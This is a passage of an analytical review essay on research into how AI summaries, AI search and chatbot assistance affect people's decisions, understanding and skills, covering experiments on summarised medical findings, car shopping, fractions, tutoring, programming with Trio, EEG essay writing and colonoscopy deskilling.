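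Peters and Chin-Yee also had three of the models summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion (the number with one divided by the number without) were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. But few people have an expert summary of every paper they want to know about. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, so AI summaries might compare better with theirs.

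The counts probably overstate the danger to readers. In one example, a study found that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary changed this to "does not significantly increase." Few people would drink more coffee because of that change in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also used the original wording as the standard without asking whether its caution was necessary, and they did not test the summaries on readers.

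All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on papers about microbes and cancer. The models' long answers were as similar to each expert's answers as the experts' answers were to one another, and the models also covered key ideas that no single expert had mentioned in full. These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether newer models preserve the limits of a finding, because an answer can contain every key idea and still omit that a drug worked for 26 weeks.

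### How a missing limit can reverse a decision

In this invented example, a trial tests a drug that prevents heart attacks but can cause serious bleeding. For every 100 patients under 65, the drug prevents two heart attacks over five years and causes one serious bleed. For every 100 patients over 75, it prevents one heart attack and causes four bleeds. The abstract gives the figures for patients under 65 and concludes that the drug benefits them. An AI summary repeats those figures but leaves out the age limit.

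A doctor reads the summary while treating an 80-year-old. If a bleed is as bad as a heart attack, the drug seems to spare patients one serious event per 100, so the doctor prescribes it. But in patients that age, it causes three more serious events per 100 than it prevents. If the summary had included the age limit, the doctor would have had a reason to look up the results for older patients and would have decided against the drug.

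Because the doctor reasoned correctly from the summary, only going back to the paper would have helped. A doctor with a 50-year-old patient could make the right decision from the same summary, so the omission could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Choosing a car with AI search

A similar mistake misled people in a shopping experiment. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length when the seats were folded down. The researchers randomly gave each person either an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences.

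The first four choices were between popular car models that GPT-3.5 handled well. For the fifth, the researchers deliberately included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 often gave the space with the seats up instead of folded down.

| Average result | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
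| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

On the first four choices, people with the language model took half as long as people without it and were at least as accurate. On the fifth, all 51 people who used it chose in line with the information it gave. That information was accurate for 24 people, who chose correctly, and wrong for the other 27, who chose wrongly without asking again.

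The way people asked may have affected the accuracy of the answers they got. Most of the people misled by a single query had pasted the whole question into the tool. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate answers, perhaps because they asked for one measurement at a time and did the comparison themselves. But people chose how to ask, so the experiment did not test whether breaking up the question prevents errors.

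Since the fifth choice was a trap, 47% does not show how often AI search misleads shoppers. Taken at face value, the results imply that the tool would lower overall accuracy if more than about 6% of choices were like the fifth:

3 points gained × (1 − h) = 46 points lost × h, so h = 3/49 ≈ 6%

Here h is the share of choices in which the model is prone to err. The three-point gain on the ordinary choices could be due to chance. If it is, any such errors would make people less accurate overall, though people would save nearly two minutes per choice. Saving that time isn't worth the lost accuracy when buying a car, but it might be when choosing a film.

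Users of the language model and users of the search engine rated their results equally reliable, but the language model's users enjoyed the task much more. They seem not to have noticed the error. A second experiment, which used an older model, GPT-3, suggests they would have checked if given a reason. Without highlighting, 26% of people chose correctly on the difficult comparison. When the tool highlighted its least certain figures in red, 53% chose correctly, mostly because more people sent a second query.

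Spatharioti and colleagues ran the experiments in spring 2023 with a tool that did not cite sources. Current AI search tools usually provide links and make fewer mistakes of this kind, but links can help only people who open them.

### Learning from summaries and from web pages

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors, studied whether people learn less from a summary even when it contains no errors. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports their seven experiments, with a total of 10,462 participants. In a typical experiment, people learned about a practical subject from an AI summary or a web search, then wrote advice about it for a friend. Those who learned from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge, even when the summaries came with web links.

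*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden. In another, people looked for ways to live more healthily using either Google's ordinary results or the AI Overview above them. Those who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, which was shorter and varied less from person to person.

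Melumad and Yun tested whether ChatGPT users gained shallower knowledge only because ChatGPT gave them less information than the web did. They had 1,979 people type a single query about gardening and then showed everyone the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary readers still gained shallower knowledge, so missing facts cannot explain the whole difference.

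Melumad and Yun argue that people learn by piecing information together from several sources, and that a summary does this for them. Their experiment fits that explanation, but summary readers also spent less time on the subject, which could explain why they understood less. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both groups the same amount of time and letting summary readers use the time they save to ask further questions. If summary readers caught up, that would mean people lose understanding only when they stop early; otherwise, the summary itself would be the problem.

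Melumad and Yun also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how its writers had learned about the subject. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. With so many participants, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the consistency of these results does not show that the loss of understanding is large.

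Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found a similar result in an earlier and much smaller experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost*. They randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google and then make a justified recommendation. The students who used ChatGPT used less mental effort but explored the question in less depth. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, the 2022 generation, whose answers may have been less detailed than today's. Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical facts suggests that better answers would not remove the difference completely.

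### What advice shows about decisions

Writing advice is a reasonable test of what someone has learned, because the writer has to recall facts, select the important ones and explain them. But the participants in Melumad and Yun's gardening experiments did not have to plant anything, so nobody could check whether they would have made worse decisions.

Short, unoriginal advice can be correct. If a vegetable should be planted after the last frost, everyone who has learned this should give the same advice, and more original advice will be worse. The 1,501 readers judged how helpful the advice seemed, without trying it. As Hedrih points out, participants received the same payment however good their advice was, and people with something at stake might study a summary more carefully or look beyond it. However, Melumad and Yun found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally.

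In the car experiment, by contrast, people who used AI search did no worse on the ordinary choices. Those choices required only four measurements and a comparison, so knowing more about SUVs would not have helped. Understanding probably matters more when a decision raises questions that the summary does not cover. Someone who has read several gardening websites may remember a warning about clay soil when they start digging, while someone who has read a summary may not know to ask about the soil. Researchers could test this by having people learn about a subject from either a summary or websites, then giving them a complication that neither source mentioned.

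Groups could also have a problem if their members all get similar advice. A committee benefits from having several members partly because one may notice what another missed. If they have all read the same summary, they are more likely to miss the same thing, even if each knows enough to decide sensibly alone.

### Feeling that one understands

Melumad and Yun's participants seem to have noticed that they had learned less, but other evidence suggests that a chatbot's explanations can lead people to overestimate their understanding.

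*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots. One gave complete answers, as ordinary chatbots do. The others made people do more of the work, for example by giving hints or asking them to explain the answer in their own words. Participants used the chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question, which a researcher graded.

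People who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average but scored only 1.90 out of 3 when tested on it. Those who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. With both scales converted to run from 0% to 100%, the first group rated its understanding at 91% and scored 63%, while the second rated its understanding at 83% and scored 79%. This comparison is rough because self-rated understanding and test scores measure different things.

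The ordinary chatbot's users also had the lowest average on the puzzle, 1.40 points out of 4. The differences in grades between the four groups were statistically significant on the puzzle but not on the concept, so the figures for the concept, which are the most striking, are less certain.

Everyone in the experiment used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot creates more false confidence than a textbook or a web search. The ordinary chatbot also gave longer answers than the other three, and some users complained that it gave too much detail, so shorter answers might have helped even without the extra work. Still, the results suggest that people who have just read a clear explanation are poor judges of whether they need to read more, which matters if they rely on that judgment to decide when to open the original.

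This does not necessarily conflict with what Melumad and Yun found, because people can know they have learned few new things and still feel that they understand the subject. For example, a gardener may know they have read only five tips and still feel ready to plant.

### The speedup illusion

People also misjudge how much time AI saves. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, finding spelling mistakes and summarising an article. In the study, 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without help. A sample of 836 people, including some of the same participants, did the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o.

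Yu and colleagues found that people expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task, but overall, working with AI was not significantly faster than working without it. People's predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they had predicted. The researchers call this mistake the speedup illusion. It was stronger among people who said they disliked having to think, but experience with AI made no difference.

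Participants rated the work as 0.61 points less effortful with AI on a seven-point scale, and the reduction was significant for 15 of the 24 tasks. Yu and colleagues suspect that people mistake less effort for less time. The experiment did not test this directly, because the people who made the predictions had not just done the tasks.

AI significantly sped up only three tasks: summarising a long article, editing a long text, and thinking of ten other words for "enjoy". Even for a short task, the user has to write a request and read the reply, so AI speeds up the work only if it saves more time than those steps take. A two-page memo may be quicker to read than to have summarised, but a summary of a fifty-page transcript can save time even if the reader checks a few passages.

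The experiment probably understates how much time AI can save in ordinary work, because Yu and colleagues chose tasks that take less than five minutes. But they analysed only correct answers that showed reasonable effort, so the timings do not include the time people lose when they act on a bad answer and have to correct the consequences.

### Documents that would otherwise go unread

Comparing a summary with careful reading of the original can understate how useful the summary is, because people skip most of the reports, studies and contracts that might be relevant to their decisions, and a summary may be the only version they ever read. Marti Hearst, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* that the great strength of generative AI is its ability to condense vast amounts of information fluently. Melumad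 also accepts that summaries are a more efficient way to acquire information, according to Wharton Human-AI Research's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* (2026). She is most concerned about students and people early in their careers, who may never learn to research a subject without AI summaries.

Another invented example shows how much the alternative to summaries matters. An analyst has two hours and ten reports, each of which takes an hour to read. One report contains a fact that should decide the question, but the analyst doesn't know which. Reading two reports gives a 20% chance of finding the fact. The analyst could instead read AI summaries of all ten in 50 minutes and then one full report. If the summary of the right report has a 70% chance of including the fact, the analyst has a 70% chance of seeing it and can then read that report to check for limits the summary left out. If no summary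 mentions the fact, the analyst can still pick a report at random, which raises the total chance to 73%.

With p as the chance that a summary keeps the decisive fact, the summaries are the better choice when:

p + (1 − p) × 0.1 > 0.2, so p > 1/9, or about 11%

Reading even mediocre summaries can therefore be much better than leaving most of the reports unread. The calculation assumes that the analyst will recognise the fact when they see it and that the summaries contain nothing false. A false statement in a summary could lead the analyst to spend the remaining hour on the wrong report, or to stop looking.

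An analyst with ten hours could read everything and would find the fact unless they overlooked it. If they relied on the summaries alone, they would have a 30% chance of missing it. Asylum officials are like this analyst, because the rules require them to read all the evidence. For them, a summary that replaces the transcript has to be about as good as the transcript, but one they use only to decide where to look can be useful even if it is incomplete.

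## Experiments in which the AI is taken away

To find out whether people do worse after using an AI, researchers take it away and compare them with people who never had it. A lower score can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

Suppose an adult who is rusty at fractions lets a chatbot solve a dozen fraction problems and then fails to solve one alone. They may have missed the practice that helped people without the chatbot improve. They may have lost skill, in which case they could have solved the problem an hour earlier. Or they may still be able to solve it but be less willing to try, because five minutes with pencil and paper seems like a lot of trouble after a dozen instant answers.

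Newcomers mainly risk missing the practice they need to build a skill, while veterans mainly risk losing a skill they already have. People in either group could also be unwilling to try without the AI, but that might change as soon as mistakes had consequences for them. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to test people before and after they use the AI, record how often they give up, and give them a reason to try.

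### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone, including (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

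People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, while people who had never had it solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

The way Liu and colleagues excluded participants probably inflated this gap. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the chatbot's answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) and only six of the 191 with it (3%), including those who failed an attention check, so the AI group probably kept many people who were weak at fractions.

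By a rough calculation, this could account for most of the gap of 17 percentage points. If 26% of the AI group would also have failed the checks without help, about 44 such people stayed in. If those 44 solved a fifth of the final problems, the rest of the AI group must have solved about 69%, and leaving the 44 out would shrink the gap to about five points.

The researchers corrected the flaw in Experiment 2. Another 667 people first tried three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers used these results to decide whom to exclude. They dropped 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups saw their screens change. This time the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group solved 77% (d = −0.20), a difference of about one problem for every five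 or six people. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Experiment 3 tested reading instead of arithmetic. Each question presented two short texts that disagreed and asked how one writer would respond to the other, which is closer to what an official does when comparing two accounts. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. The gap between the groups was larger (d = −0.42) than in Experiment 2, but its size is less certain because only 168 people remained after exclusions.

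| Experiment | Solved alone: had used AI | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, corrected exclusions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, the difference in skipping is about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that does not depend on ability, because a wrong answer carried no penalty. But people who don't know how to solve a problem have more reason to skip it, and people who are tired of trying can type a careless answer instead of skipping. The skips suggest that willingness to try explains part of the difference in problems solved, but they don't show how much.

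Missed practice probably also contributed, at least in the fractions experiment. People without AI had worked through 11 or 12 more problems by themselves, and one of the three final problems was identical to one they had already done. Participants also saw the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer, so people who copied right answers from the chatbot would have seen fewer corrections.

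Practice is a weaker explanation for the reading result, because five questions can hardly make an adult a better reader. But they could have made participants familiar with the format, since most required the same kind of comparison.

### People who asked for answers

After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Those who had mainly asked it for answers did worst:

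| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved alone | Skipped | Change in share solved since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may reflect existing differences between the two groups rather than the effect of the chatbot. The 37 who ignored it solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than people who never had it. Ignoring a chatbot cannot teach anyone more about fractions than not having one, so these 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start. If the strongest participants ignored the chatbot, those who asked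 it for answers would look weak by comparison even if it had done them no harm.

The groups did not differ significantly on the three problems they solved before getting the chatbot, but those problems were easy, so they were a weak test of who would struggle with harder ones. Liu and colleagues accept that these comparisons do not establish cause.

The random assignment allows a rough estimate of the harm to the 61% who asked for answers. Access to the chatbot lowered the whole group's score by about six points. If all the harm fell on those who asked for answers, they lost about ten points on average. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers have to randomly assign people to get either answers or hints.

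### A plain chatbot and a guided tutor

An experiment in a Turkish high school came close to doing this. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

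Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third set had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers also supplied the tutor with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimated effects, from which these average scores follow:

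| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used textbooks. Average scores were low, so this was a loss of 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.19 standard deviations, almost the same as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

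The tutor neither raised nor lowered exam scores, although practice scores more than doubled among students who used it. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success. The students misjudged the tools too. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

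Bastani and colleagues examined whether students had learned the chatbot's mistakes. It answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. If students had learned its faulty reasoning, they should have done especially badly on the matching exam problems. The researchers found no clear sign of this, although faulty reasoning did lower practice scores. They conclude that students mostly copied the answers without taking them in. The most common request to the plain chatbot was for the answer, which fits this explanation.

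The evidence for copying is good but not conclusive. For a problem that the chatbot always got right, the researchers' statistical model gives an exam loss of about 3.5 points. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no loss or from the overall loss of 5.4. The tutor also differed from the plain chatbot both by giving hints and by having the right solutions, so the experiment does not show how much each mattered.

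Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did. If exam scores fall because students copy answers, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further but would not prevent the fall in exam scores.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Workers also learn on the job, often while trying to finish a task quickly. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), research done for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested how AI affects this kind of learning. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library that lets a program do several things at once. They gave the programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution to both tasks.

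Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.74), but with only 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group did not finish significantly faster. Some people spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask the assistant. The four who had it write all the code were the fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI, but they scored only 39% on the quiz.

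Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens to see why those without AI had learned more. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with it ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstandings of how Trio works, which people had to correct to get their program to run. The two groups differed most on quiz questions about finding faults in code, which is a large part of supervising an AI's programming work. The group without AI learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task.

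Among those who had the assistant, scores varied widely with how they used it. The two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, while the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people chose how to use the AI, and groups of two and four are far too small to support advice on how best to use it.

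Shen and Tamkin also found it hard to keep AI out of such experiments. In early trials on one online platform, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, they changed platforms and checked the screen recordings for AI use. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use AI on the final problems. If some did, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured gap, depending on which group cheated more.

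### Brain activity during essay writing

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is also among the weakest. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They then calculated connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically linked. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT.

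ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. In early sessions, 83% could not recall a sentence from the essay they had just finished, according to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026).

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and switched conditions. The nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and had reduced connectivity in two bands of brain waves. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a "cognitive debt", meaning that people who let AI do their thinking are worse off later.

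Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that the experiment was too small. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran as many as 1,000 statistical comparisons for the EEG alone. That many comparisons will produce some differences by chance, and they did not explain clearly how they had allowed for this.

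Another objection is that weaker connectivity could reflect a different strategy, shifting attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking. Someone who quotes their essay poorly may also still understand its argument. People have less reason to remember a sentence they did not compose, just as a manager may be unable to quote a letter an assistant drafted. Stanković and colleagues add that people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used nothing, so outside help did not impair memory in general.

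Another problem with the fourth session is that participants wrote on topics they had already seen. Without a group that wrote about a familiar topic using the same tool as before, the researchers could not separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repetition. The nine people who gave up ChatGPT also had less practice at writing unaided essays in the laboratory than participants who had already written three. The researchers call the study preliminary on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website.

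*Four Types of LLM Reliance* also describes a randomized experiment with 117 people. Those who wrote with ChatGPT produced better essays than people who had a human expert, a checklist or no support, but they did not show a corresponding gain in knowledge of the subject. They may have learned as much as everyone else, so this is a milder result than a loss of knowledge.

Shen and Tamkin describe two earlier studies with similarly mild results. In one, AI improved people's work on tasks such as writing a performance review, but they did no better on later tasks without it. In the other, AI gave consultants technical abilities that they lost when it was taken away, so the researchers called it an "exoskeleton". People in these studies failed to keep a benefit, which is different from becoming worse than they would have been if they had never used the AI.

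### When AI tutoring helps

In other trials, people learned more with AI than without it. The largest, reported in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), involved 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot, in half of the weekly lessons, while the other classrooms continued with ordinary lessons. Students in the Gemini classrooms improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the Gemini lessons had no effect.

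Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain from about 12 hours of lessons to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students there typically advance by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the same gain would equal much less time in a school where students learn faster.

Google also had an interest in the result, although it registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable figures later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that about a fifth of the students are missing from the main analysis. Because the trial compared whole lessons, the gain may have come partly from using computers or from changes in how teachers taught.

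Students gained from using Gemini, while the Turkish students with a plain chatbot did not, but the two trials differed in too many ways to show why. The students, the length of the lessons and the generation of AI were all different. How students used the AI may also have mattered. Google says that in over 90% of conversations, the Gemini students were trying to understand the material, not just looking for answers. But the Turkish tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, also produced no gain on the exam.

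In smaller trials, too, the effect of AI seems to depend on how people use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial by Gan and colleagues (2026) in which 95 undergraduates reviewed material on construction engineering. When later tested without AI, those who had used it with a structured method for questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. Those who had used AI without the method scored about the same as the slide group. The 0.86 gain is unusually large for a short intervention and, with about 30 people in each group, may be partly due to chance.

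Guidance did not help in a larger trial by Franco and colleagues (2026), which the same review describes. They taught 572 University of Nottingham students some Esperanto through a 15-minute lesson and about 20 minutes of practice. One group could use ChatGPT freely, a second could also read brief written advice on using it to learn, and a third could only browse the web. All three groups did about equally well on an exam they took without help and had a financial incentive to do well on. With around 190 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small loss, but probably not one as large as Shen and Tamkin found.

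Students with ChatGPT also attempted fewer practice questions, so practising less does not always lead to a lower score. Better explanations may have made up for the missed practice.

People can learn from AI explanations even when nobody asks them to hold back. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an older experiment with 274 people. Mathematics help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from those with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had prepared the help beforehand, so learners could not simply tell a chatbot to do the work.

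The design of the tool may matter at universities too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from AI that teachers had designed for their own courses.

AI may also teach people on the job. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the Turkish students with customer support agents whose AI suggested replies. When the AI broke down, agents who had been using it kept some of their improvement. Tsipursky suggests that they learned because they saw how customers reacted to each reply and then handled the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the feedback, and the breakdowns were not a randomized experiment.

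These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI harms learning in itself, and fit better with the view that it matters whether AI replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, makes the same distinction, noting that two programmers can produce identical work with AI while only one of them is learning. Signs that AI was replacing practice went along with slower growth in skill among programmers without links to elite competition teams, but not among those with such links. The programmers chose how to practise, so this is a correlation, but the study covers years instead of minutes.

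### Missed practice, lost skill or less effort

Missed practice best explains most of the losses in these experiments. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. Bastani's students had only recently covered the topics in class. Their exam counted towards their grades, so unwillingness to try is a less likely explanation, though some students may have given up anyway.

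None of the experiments shows that AI made people lose a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they tested the same people before and after they used the chatbot. Among those who asked it for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 percentage points lower at the end than at the beginning. But the last three problems were harder than the first three, so scores could have fallen even if ability had not changed. People without AI improved by one percentage point, perhaps because practice made up for the harder problems. An adult also seems unlikely to forget in ten minutes a method learned over years at school.

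Better evidence of lost skill comes from studies that followed people for months, such as the 1971 study of pilots who had stopped flying and the contested study of doctors performing colonoscopies.

Lower willingness to try is the newest and least tested of the three explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every task to go that quickly, so ordinary effort feels excessive. They may also never find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could solve. The experiments measured neither expectations about time nor people's beliefs about their own ability.

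Paying people for each right answer would have been a simple test. If the gap had closed, unwillingness would be the likely cause, and if it had stayed the same, missed practice would be more likely. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people solved many more puzzles without a chatbot when they received payment and feedback, so effort can greatly affect results in online studies where participants otherwise have nothing at stake.

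| Study | Time with AI | When people worked without it | Causes it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Less than 15 minutes | Immediately afterwards | Missed practice and less effort, but not how much each contributed |
| Bastani and colleagues | Part of four 90-minute sessions | At the end of each session | Mainly missed practice |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately afterwards | Missed practice, possibly less effort, but not lost skill |
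| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three essay sessions | In a fourth session, within four months of the start | None reliably, with nine people switching from AI to no tools |

The intervals are too short to show whether the losses fade or grow. Students who learn less from one session may be less prepared for the next, but Bastani and colleagues tested them only on the topic they had just practised.

Liu and colleagues cite one longer-term randomized trial, by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework later retained less of the material. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) says its authors know of no study following people for several years that could establish a lasting decline in unaided reasoning.

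Companies' records cover more people and longer periods than experiments do, but they rarely show what people can do without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock-formation gap". Records of AI use show people applying the stock of skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are forming new ones, but only on a small scale. A company could therefore see output rise for years while its newest employees learned less than their predecessors had.

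A better experiment would follow both newcomers and experienced workers. Researchers would test everyone without AI, randomly assign some of them to use AI for several months, and then test everyone again without it on equally difficult problems, paying half the participants for right answers. If people who had used AI scored lower than they had before, even when paid, that would suggest they had lost skill. If newcomers with AI improved, but less than newcomers without it, they more likely missed out on practice. Retesting everyone after a few days of unaided work would show how quickly the AI users could catch up.

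## What workplace records, chat logs and surveys show

Hospital and company records of experienced people doing their real jobs can reveal a loss of skill that short experiments would miss. But workplaces rarely introduce AI at random, and other changes that happen at the same time can look like a loss of skill.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths while slowly withdrawing it. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

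*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such a system in November and December 2021. The centres were in a randomized trial of AI, so the system switched on or off according to the date, and doctors worked sometimes with it and sometimes without. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after the system was introduced with those from the three months before. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

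Before they began using AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data fit anything from a slight fall to a large one. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

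The records don't show doctors missing more of the most dangerous growths after the AI arrived. Doctors found the same average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers before the AI arrived and eight afterwards, but cancers are too rare in a sample this size for those counts to be reassuring.

The fall also varied greatly between centres. These figures follow from the counts that Budzyń and colleagues report:

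| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

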